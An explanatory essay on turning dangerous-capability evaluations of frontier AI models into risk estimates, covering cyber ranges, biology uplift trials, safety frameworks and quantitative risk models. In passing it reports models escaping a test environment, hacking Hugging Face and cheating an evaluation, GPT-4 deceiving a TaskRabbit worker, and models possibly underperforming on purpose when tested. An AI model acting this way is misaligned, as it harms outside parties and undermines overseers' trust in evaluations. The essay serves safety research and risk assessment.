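# Combining dangerous-capability evaluations into one risk management framework for frontier AI

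## Capability tests and the steps of risk management

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and some public institutes test them for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Risk management, which has long been used in aviation and nuclear power, means working out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad each outcome is, and keeping the risk below an accepted level. Since about 2023, AI developers have tried to use these evaluations in risk management. This is difficult because each evaluation covers one domain, while the developer has to make one decision about the whole model.

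OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 is a recent case. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for Astra and its sibling model Sol, has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes ratings showing that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold, one level lower, in the other two categories. OpenAI still released it, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and less than High in self-improvement. Its one overall statement was that the safeguards were there "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

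The separate results cannot be added together because they are not in the same units. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 assigns a capability class for weapons, treating the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. For AI research, it reports on a rate, and Anthropic's internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. For cyberattack, it mostly compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models, which it matches or exceeds on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic states a level of risk only for misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, and rates that risk "low".

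### The main kinds of test

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes an evaluation as a structured test of what a model can do in a given domain. Developers run several evaluations, then analyse the results together with expert judgement. The tests vary widely in cost and in how much they can show.

Question sets are the cheapest capability tests. Developers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that a malicious actor might want. A computer can run and mark a question set quickly, so it is useful for comparing a new model with an old one. But a correct answer is only indirectly linked to real damage, and once the best models all score near the top, the set no longer distinguishes between them. A low score can also be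 misleading, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that lacks the knowledge.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, and the model must work out the steps itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested the OpenAI models without the guardrails in the public versions because it wanted to measure the models' underlying ability.

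The result may overstate or understate what the model could do against a real company. The model's goal was to obtain the encrypted form of a system administrator's password on a network smaller and simpler than a real one. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian, points out that the network had no cloud services, no real users and no security team watching for intruders. The test therefore didn't show whether the model would have gone unnoticed. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the simulated network was probably better defended than many real ones, and AISI regards its results as a minimum.

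In expert red-teaming, specialists play attackers or malicious users and follow whatever leads the model gives them. This takes longer than an automated test but can explore a complicated scenario in more depth. The classic example is the testing of GPT-4 before its wider release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recounts how OpenAI and its red-teamers probed the model's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemical compounds. In a related test, an outside group, ARC Evals, had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

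Trials with human participants measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability from using the model, by comparing a group that has the model with a control group that doesn't. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, cites two such trials in biology. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with the model.) In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and access to AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage process. The results are reasonably compatible, since the first trial tested writing a protocol and the second tested laboratory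 work. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Developers combine these tests in a rough order of effort, which the Frontier Model Forum sets out:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough. It mostly uses question sets and takes days. The comparison is only as good as the earlier verdict.
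- A bottleneck assessment looks for the particular ability that experts believe stands between an actor and severe harm, such as the laboratory skill that a novice lacks. It can take from a few days to a couple of weeks.
- A threat simulation has people or models work through a large part of an attack from end to end, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous parts. These studies cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically, to gauge risk across the field, instead of for every model.

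In practice, developers follow this order loosely. A developer may run a human trial early just to check its assumptions about where the bottleneck is.

### Hazard, harm, risk and propensity

Suppose a criminal group gets hold of a model as capable as the one that broke into Zero Energy. The hazard, or source of possible harm, is the model's ability to find its way through a company's network. The harm is the resulting damage, such as a hospital being unable to open its patient records for a week. The risk covers the ways that harm could happen, and how likely and severe each would be. Estimating it requires working out how many groups would try, how often they would get past the developer's safeguards, whether the hospital's staff would notice in time, and how much the week without records would cost and damage people's health.

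The risk can change with the user even when the hazard stays the same. CSIS explains that a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state each start with a different share of what an attack requires, so the same model adds something different for each.

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. In the hospital example, the criminals supply the intention, so the model needs only the capability. Propensity also mattered in a July 2026 incident disclosed by OpenAI. Models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation found a route out of their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Their hacking skill was a capability, but their use of it against a company outside the test reflected a propensity that a score for hacking skill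 would not have revealed in advance.

Testing for propensity is harder than testing for capability. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says, when asked, that it does not mind being shut down. This answer is little evidence of how the model would act if it could actually prevent the shutdown. They therefore propose, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this rule, a developer that finds such capabilities needs strong evidence about safeguards and behaviour before releasing the model.

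### Where a test enters the five steps

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its outline of ordinary risk management from a 2005 review by Raz and Hillson, who found five steps common to most industries: planning, identification, analysis, treatment, and control and monitoring. The cyber example can illustrate all five steps.

In planning, the developer decides who is responsible, what resources they have and how much risk is acceptable, before it knows the results. As one example of a risk limit, Campos and colleagues give a maximum 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers separate the people who test a model from those who build it. Some also separate the testers from the executives who make the final decision, so that the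 testers do not work under the pressure of the project.

Identification means listing the ways harm could arise. For cyberattack, one entry might be a criminal group that uses the model to find weaknesses in hospital software. Some entries come from published research, but others have to come from open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has written down yet. Campos and colleagues mention long context, the ability to take in a great deal of text at once. A risk assessment may assume that a model is dangerous only because of what it learned in training, which is no longer true once a user can give the model a stack of papers to read.

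In the analysis step, analysts estimate how likely and how serious each entry on the list is, and capability tests are mainly used here. According to Engadget, AISI's earlier hacking tests contained an attack path planted by the designers. Zero Energy had no such path, so twelve successes in twelve attempts measure whether a model can find its own way into a company network, for one step of one scenario and under the conditions of the test. The other steps still need estimates from other sources.

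Treatment covers the measures that reduce the risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or identity checks before a user gets access to the model's full cyber abilities. Tests are useful here too, for measuring how well these safeguards work. In the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside tester, found no distinct step up in the model's biological capabilities. But with the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier models had refused them. A test of capability alone would have missed this problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task. The risk that remains after all such measures is the residual risk, which the developer accepts when it releases a model.

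Monitoring continues after release because a model can improve as users find new ways to prompt it, other companies build tools around it, and the developer updates it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Campos and colleagues match identification to "map", analysis to "measure" and treatment to "manage", and treat "govern" as including the responsibilities that Raz and Hillson place under planning. They also move the choice of an acceptable level of risk from planning into analysis, because the level may take a different form in each domain, such as economic damage for cyberattack and casualties for biology. This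 makes each limit easier to state, but anyone combining the results must later decide whether to compare money with lives.

### From test results to company policy

In standard risk management, testing is the third step, after the developer has decided how much risk it will accept and identified the risks that concern it. Frontier AI developers followed a different order. ARC Evals had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release when Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal for evaluating extreme risks in May 2023. The group, drawn from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and research institutes, defined extreme risks as those that could cause damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and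 self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself).

The paper proposed that test results should feed a risk assessment, which should then "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, release and security. A developer would test smaller models for early warnings before a large training run, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run, before release and afterwards. Bad enough results would be a reason to delay or pause training, train a weaker model or hold back the release. The paper did not settle whether results should inform or bind decisions, which matters because only a binding result would stop a developer from weighing the danger against a competitor's launch date. It also called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, because some of the danger depends on the world outside the model and nobody will think of some routes to harm in time to write tests for them.

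Company policies followed within months. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Such documents, known as safety frameworks, list abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. The developer tests for those abilities. If it finds them, it must strengthen its safeguards or, under some frameworks, reassess the remaining risk. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

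These early frameworks made little use of the five steps. Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at SaferAI, which had published its own analysis of the policies, found in 2025 that they generally did not draw on the risk management literature and lacked a well-defined limit on acceptable risk. Without such a limit, a developer can pass or fail a model in each domain and still have no figure or rule for judging the model's overall risk from the separate results. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous scenarios to involve several capabilities at once, and left the question of which combinations matter to later research. The break-in at Hugging Face involved both a capability and a propensity, which developers usually test separately.

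People other than the developer also need to check any such judgement, but it is unclear what would count as a successful check. Anthropic reports that external testing of Opus 5.5 gave findings "consistent with" its own conclusion on AI research. That could mean that outsiders obtained the same scores on the same tasks, or that they reached a similar conclusion by other means. Sometimes only the second is possible. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 private results from seven academics. An outside team without those results would have to build a similar test from new experiments. If the scores then agreed, someone would still have to decide whether the team had replicated the score, the finding about the model's ability,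 or the risk judgement that OpenAI based on that finding.

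## Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer would like to conclude that the model adds little risk in that area. Suppose a model fails to break into a simulated hospital network. To conclude that it would be little help to criminals who attack real hospitals, the developer has to accept four premises:

1. The test drew out the model's full ability.
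2. The test tasks resemble the step that an attacker would really have to carry out.
3. That step is what holds attackers back.
4. Attackers will get no more ability from the model than the testers did, for example by using a later version or better tools.

If all four assumptions are true, the criminals are stuck at a step where the model can't help them. If any of them is false, the model could fail the test and still add a lot of risk. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that regulators require developers to identify and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if they can't.

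### From a failed test to low risk

Testers have no reliable way of knowing when they have done enough elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type, and nothing in that score showed that the model could do much better. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model a different scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts.

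A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Developers can partly counter this by training the model further on examples of the dangerous task, but they can't do that for a kind of attack nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that elicitation may get easier as developers train models for long tasks and the models depend less on special scaffolds, but they call this prediction very uncertain.

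Testers also have to use stand-ins, because they can't ask a model to build a real weapon or attack a hospital. A model can fail a stand-in for reasons that have little to do with the dangerous step. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an organisation that runs industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

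Researchers can check the tasks they use as stand-ins for harmful tasks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest measuring how similar various tasks are, then trusting a stand-in only if scores on it predict scores on similar tasks. Their example of a minimum standard is that the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in those other scores. This could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained, which seems lenient for a decision about weapons. Researchers also can't run the final check, against the harmful task itself.

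The premise about what holds attackers back is a claim about people, so testing the model alone gives no evidence for it. In biology, the usual candidate is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only from hands-on practice. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a model's failure to teach advanced techniques isn't very reassuring, since an attacker could do without those techniques and use the model for something else, such as planning. The laboratory trial mentioned earlier provides some evidence against their view. Only 9 of 153 novices completed the central tasks in eight weeks, so something clearly held most of them back.

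Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model with one set of tools. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had failed in April, so anyone reassured by that result had to reconsider a month later. Attackers may also have bigger budgets than the testers, or combine several models.

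Barnett and Thiergart, who raise this worry, also give the best reply to it. To assess misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, not to find everything it could do. They may well be better, because a developer can give them a version without safety training and let them train it further for the dangerous task. This argument is fairly convincing for amateur attackers but weaker for states, which have their own specialists. It fails if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then do whatever the testers did. It also doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

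For attackers with modest means, a developer can defend the premises about elicitation and later improvements reasonably well. But better elicitation does not correct a test that poorly represents the real task, or a wrong guess about what limits attackers.

### Lower and upper bounds

A model's success on a task is firmer evidence about its ability than a failure. Success shows that the model can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its ability. They argue that evaluators cannot establish an upper bound by observing the model's behavior.

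A capability score is uncertain both because testers run few trials and because it covers only the set-up they tested. If a model fails ten independent runs of a test, its true success rate could still be about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. An attacker who made ten attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model succeeds in all twelve runs, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's Zero Energy network, the same reasoning puts its true rate at 78% or more. Extra runs would narrow both ranges, but only for the prompt, scaffold and budget in the test. A single success shows that some set-up works, but to show that the model can't do the task, testers would have to rule out every set-up, including those that nobody has invented yet.

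Testers sometimes limit the set-up on purpose. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

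A lower bound on capability measured with one set of questions may not hold for other problems. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set. But it may do better or worse on the problems attackers face, which don't come from that set.

### From a high score to high risk

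Inferring high risk from a high score requires further assumptions. Attackers must be able to use the capability despite the developer's safeguards. The real target must be no harder than the test, and the rest of the attack must also work. Attackers must also be unable to do just as well without the model, since otherwise the model adds no risk.

AISI's simulated network attacks show how much a demanding test can establish. In one of them, The Last Ones, a model has to get through a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The model has to explore the network, steal login details, move from one machine to another and figure out how unfamiliar software works. It has a standard kit of hacking tools and can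 use up to 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These are strong results on the technical middle of an attack, but the simulation leaves out much of what surrounds it:

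- The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to find a way in.
- There are no active defenders, and the defensive software that many companies run is missing.
- The model loses nothing by doing things that would set off security alerts.

AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

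Zero Energy, which AISI made public in December 2026, was an attempt to remove some of these limits. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved it in all 11 of its completed runs. These results make it much harder to argue that the models succeed only against easy targets.

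But the range still differed from a real company in ways that helped the models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). No security team backed up the network's automated protection. A Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off for technical reasons, although the model's goal was to obtain such a secret. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to fix this and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

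The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the task as it was set, because a bigger budget, a better scaffold or a human helper could all improve the results. But the models had a head start, so the results aren't a floor for breaking into a company from the outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as similarly saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still urged companies to close off possible routes of attack.

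The models' safeguards were off during these tests, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could get the same help from the public versions. They also don't measure added risk directly. Criminals already break into company networks without AI, so the added risk depends on how many more attacks they could carry out with it, or how much better those attacks would be. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

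### What uplift studies add

Uplift studies measure this kind of help, and their results include the user's mistakes as well as the model's ability. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. They then calculate two ratios:

U = (people with the model) ÷ (people alone)

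S = (people with the model) ÷ (people alone or the model alone, whichever is better)

The uplift, U, is the novices' score with the model divided by their score alone. S is their score with the model divided by the higher of their score alone and the model's score alone, so S is above 1 only when the combination beats both. Suppose novices solve 10% of a set of problems, the model solves 50%, and novices using the model solve 40%. U is 4, so the model makes these novices far more capable, but S is 0.8, so they would have scored higher by submitting the model's answers unchanged.

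Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models alone often beat the novices using them. Testing only the models would have overstated what these novices could do, while the novices' scores understated what a more skilled person could get from the same models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 doing the longer coding tasks.

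If nobody succeeds without the model, the uplift ratio (U) is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible for those users. The ratio also doesn't show the starting success rate. Going from 1 success in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 gives the same U as going from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2, though the second change would probably matter far more. To turn either change into an expected amount of harm, analysts need a scenario with estimates for the other steps.

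Uplift studies can also take months, and by then the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its scores on cheaper tests, using a statistical model fitted to past studies. They would save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. This would need a good stock of past studies, but they found that the existing ones often were too small, lacked control groups or used incompatible methods.

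### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on uplift in physical biology, from a randomised trial that it describes as the largest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 participants with very little laboratory experience had access to a well-equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block dangerous requests.

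The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group with only the internet (6.6%). The group with models did no better, but the comparison is very uncertain because so few participants succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

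Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The range was again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62, with roughly an 85% chance that the effect was positive.

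Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be a problem. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that "no significant difference" should never count as evidence of safety by itself. Researchers should decide beforehand what size of effect would worry them, then check whether the data rule it out. One of their examples is a fivefold increase. The trial gives good evidence against an effect that large for these novices and models, but it can't rule out a doubling.

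Participants in the trial also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so a real attempt would be harder. But they were beginners with only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Someone with more skill or better tools might have got more help from the models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

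A later analysis suggests that the age of these models matters. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right fragments from a list before assembling them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed for lack of hands-on skill.

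The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had ordered wrong fragments along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% could be too high for an average novice. Still, choosing fragments is a problem that a model can solve on a screen, and the models often got it wrong.

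Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They expect that new trials could find more uplift. That is plausible, but they checked the models' advice and didn't have novices use the new models. Better advice on fragments would get more people past that step, but they would still have to assemble the DNA and produce the virus, which few people in either group managed.

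## Risk models that connect test results to harm

An AI model that gives a novice better advice on DNA fragments removes one of several obstacles to causing harm. An analyst can use a risk model to estimate how much that matters. A risk model consists of one or more scenarios, each a chain of events from a hazard to a specific harm, with an estimate for every link. A test result can then inform the estimate for one link instead of being treated as a measure of the whole risk.

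In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk through three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? One set of answers might be that a criminal group locks a hospital's patient records with ransomware (software that makes files unusable until the victim pays), that each attempt has a 4% chance of success, and that a success costs $5 million. A complete risk model would contain one such set for each way that things could go wrong.

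Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, start from this definition and argue that analysts need both scenarios and estimates. An estimate made without scenarios may leave out most of what could go wrong, and analysts need estimates to weigh a risk against its costs and benefits. The paper finds that AI research has mostly done one without the other. Researchers tend to put numbers on whatever existing tests measure, which may not be the most important link in the path to harm.

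### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. A reactor's emergency cooling might fail if both of its pumps break down, or if the power supply they share goes off. The analyst keeps dividing the causes until each is simple enough to estimate, then combines their probabilities to get the probability of the original failure. Nuclear engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a safety system will fail when it is needed. Aircraft makers use them to show regulators that the worst failures are rare enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

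An event tree starts from an event and works forwards. For example, after a pipe bursts, the reactor either shuts down or doesn't, the emergency cooling either starts or doesn't, and so on, until each branch ends in a safe plant or a damaged core. Nuclear engineers often use an event tree to set out the sequence and fault trees to calculate the probabilities at its branches.

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each event given its causes. It is most useful when one cause affects several events. Suppose each of two pumps fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, so an analyst who left out the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven. In a cyberattack,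 the attacker's skill can be a shared cause like the flood, because it changes the odds at every step.

AI developers can borrow only part of this tradition. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against the worst events. Such guarantees are much harder to give for an AI model, because it is produced by training and nobody has a design from which to prove what it won't do.

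### From a benchmark score to dollars of damage

Most of Campos and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which published a full method for modeling AI risk in December 2025. Murray and colleagues developed the method's six steps by working on cyberattacks, where analysts can measure much of the harm in money.

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the analysts drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favour types of attack that have been common in the past. They also try to cover the different ways AI could help attackers: making an attack more effective, letting the same people attack more often, or allowing something that was previously impossible.

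In the second step, they break each scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attacker usually has to complete several steps, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the figure for the third step is the chance of success for an attacker who has already completed the first two. When an attacker can try two routes to the same place, the probability of getting in is one minus the probability that both fail. If phishing (tricking staff by email) works 30% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, then both fail 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8) and an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time.

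Deciding how finely to divide the attack takes judgement. Small steps are easier for experts to estimate and more likely to match a single test. But a detailed chain leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole. Experts may also picture different attacks while estimating the steps, and then the product of their estimates doesn't describe any real attack.

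Third, the analysts estimate the baseline risk, meaning the risk without AI. They use past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist reviews the figures. To test this review, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with their supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a real mistake that the analysts found plausible.

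Fourth, they choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how large a risk is. Red-teaming and uplift studies could provide these, but they are expensive and their results are soon out of date. Incident reports could too, but there are too few about AI. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks. They look for ones that the best AI models are still far from completing, that other researchers trust, and that contain tasks resembling a step in the scenario. They also need to rank the tasks by difficulty.

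The fifth step is to turn benchmark performance into estimates for the scenario. No data directly connect the two, so the framework relies on expert judgment. Each expert sees a benchmark task, assumes it is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and estimates how likely a criminal group using that model is to complete a given step of the attack. A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The expert repeats this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark performance to the group's probability of success.

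The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a procedure that aims to reduce overconfidence. They first work alone, each giving the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Then they discuss their reasons and revise their numbers. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

SaferAI had already tried this in a small pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about the creation and use of malicious software, one step of an attack on a large American company. The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's time. The experts considered five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

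The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. They put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. If nothing else in the scenario changed, the expected damage would rise in proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the existing models and 1.6 to 2.6 with the stronger one. These figures are rough because only seven experts answered every question, with 15 minutes for each puzzle, and they disagreed widely. The organisers left out the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

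The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times, and the analysts use the resulting distribution of totals to estimate the chance that the expected damage exceeds a given sum. Each run uses only one expert's values, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's.

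### How small increases multiply

An invented example shows why combining the factors matters. Suppose 100 criminal groups attack hospitals with ransomware, and AI makes each part of their work a little easier.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% |
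| Chance of then reaching the patient records | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Chance of then locking them | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $5m | $5m | none |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$40m** | **$162m** | **about fourfold** |

Without AI, the groups make 200 attempts a year and 4% succeed, which gives 8 successful attacks. With AI, they make 360 attempts and 9% succeed, which gives about 32. The risk quadruples even though no single factor in the table rises by more than half, so a tester who looked at only one row might reasonably have found the change modest.

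SaferAI also calculates how much each factor contributes to the increase. Because the factors multiply, it assigns each one a share proportional to the logarithm of its growth. In this example, the three success probabilities together account for 58% of the increase, the extra attempts for 29% and the extra groups for 13%. A defender with limited money might therefore start with the hospital's network security. Police action against new groups would be a lower priority unless it were much cheaper.

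### Nine kinds of cyberattack

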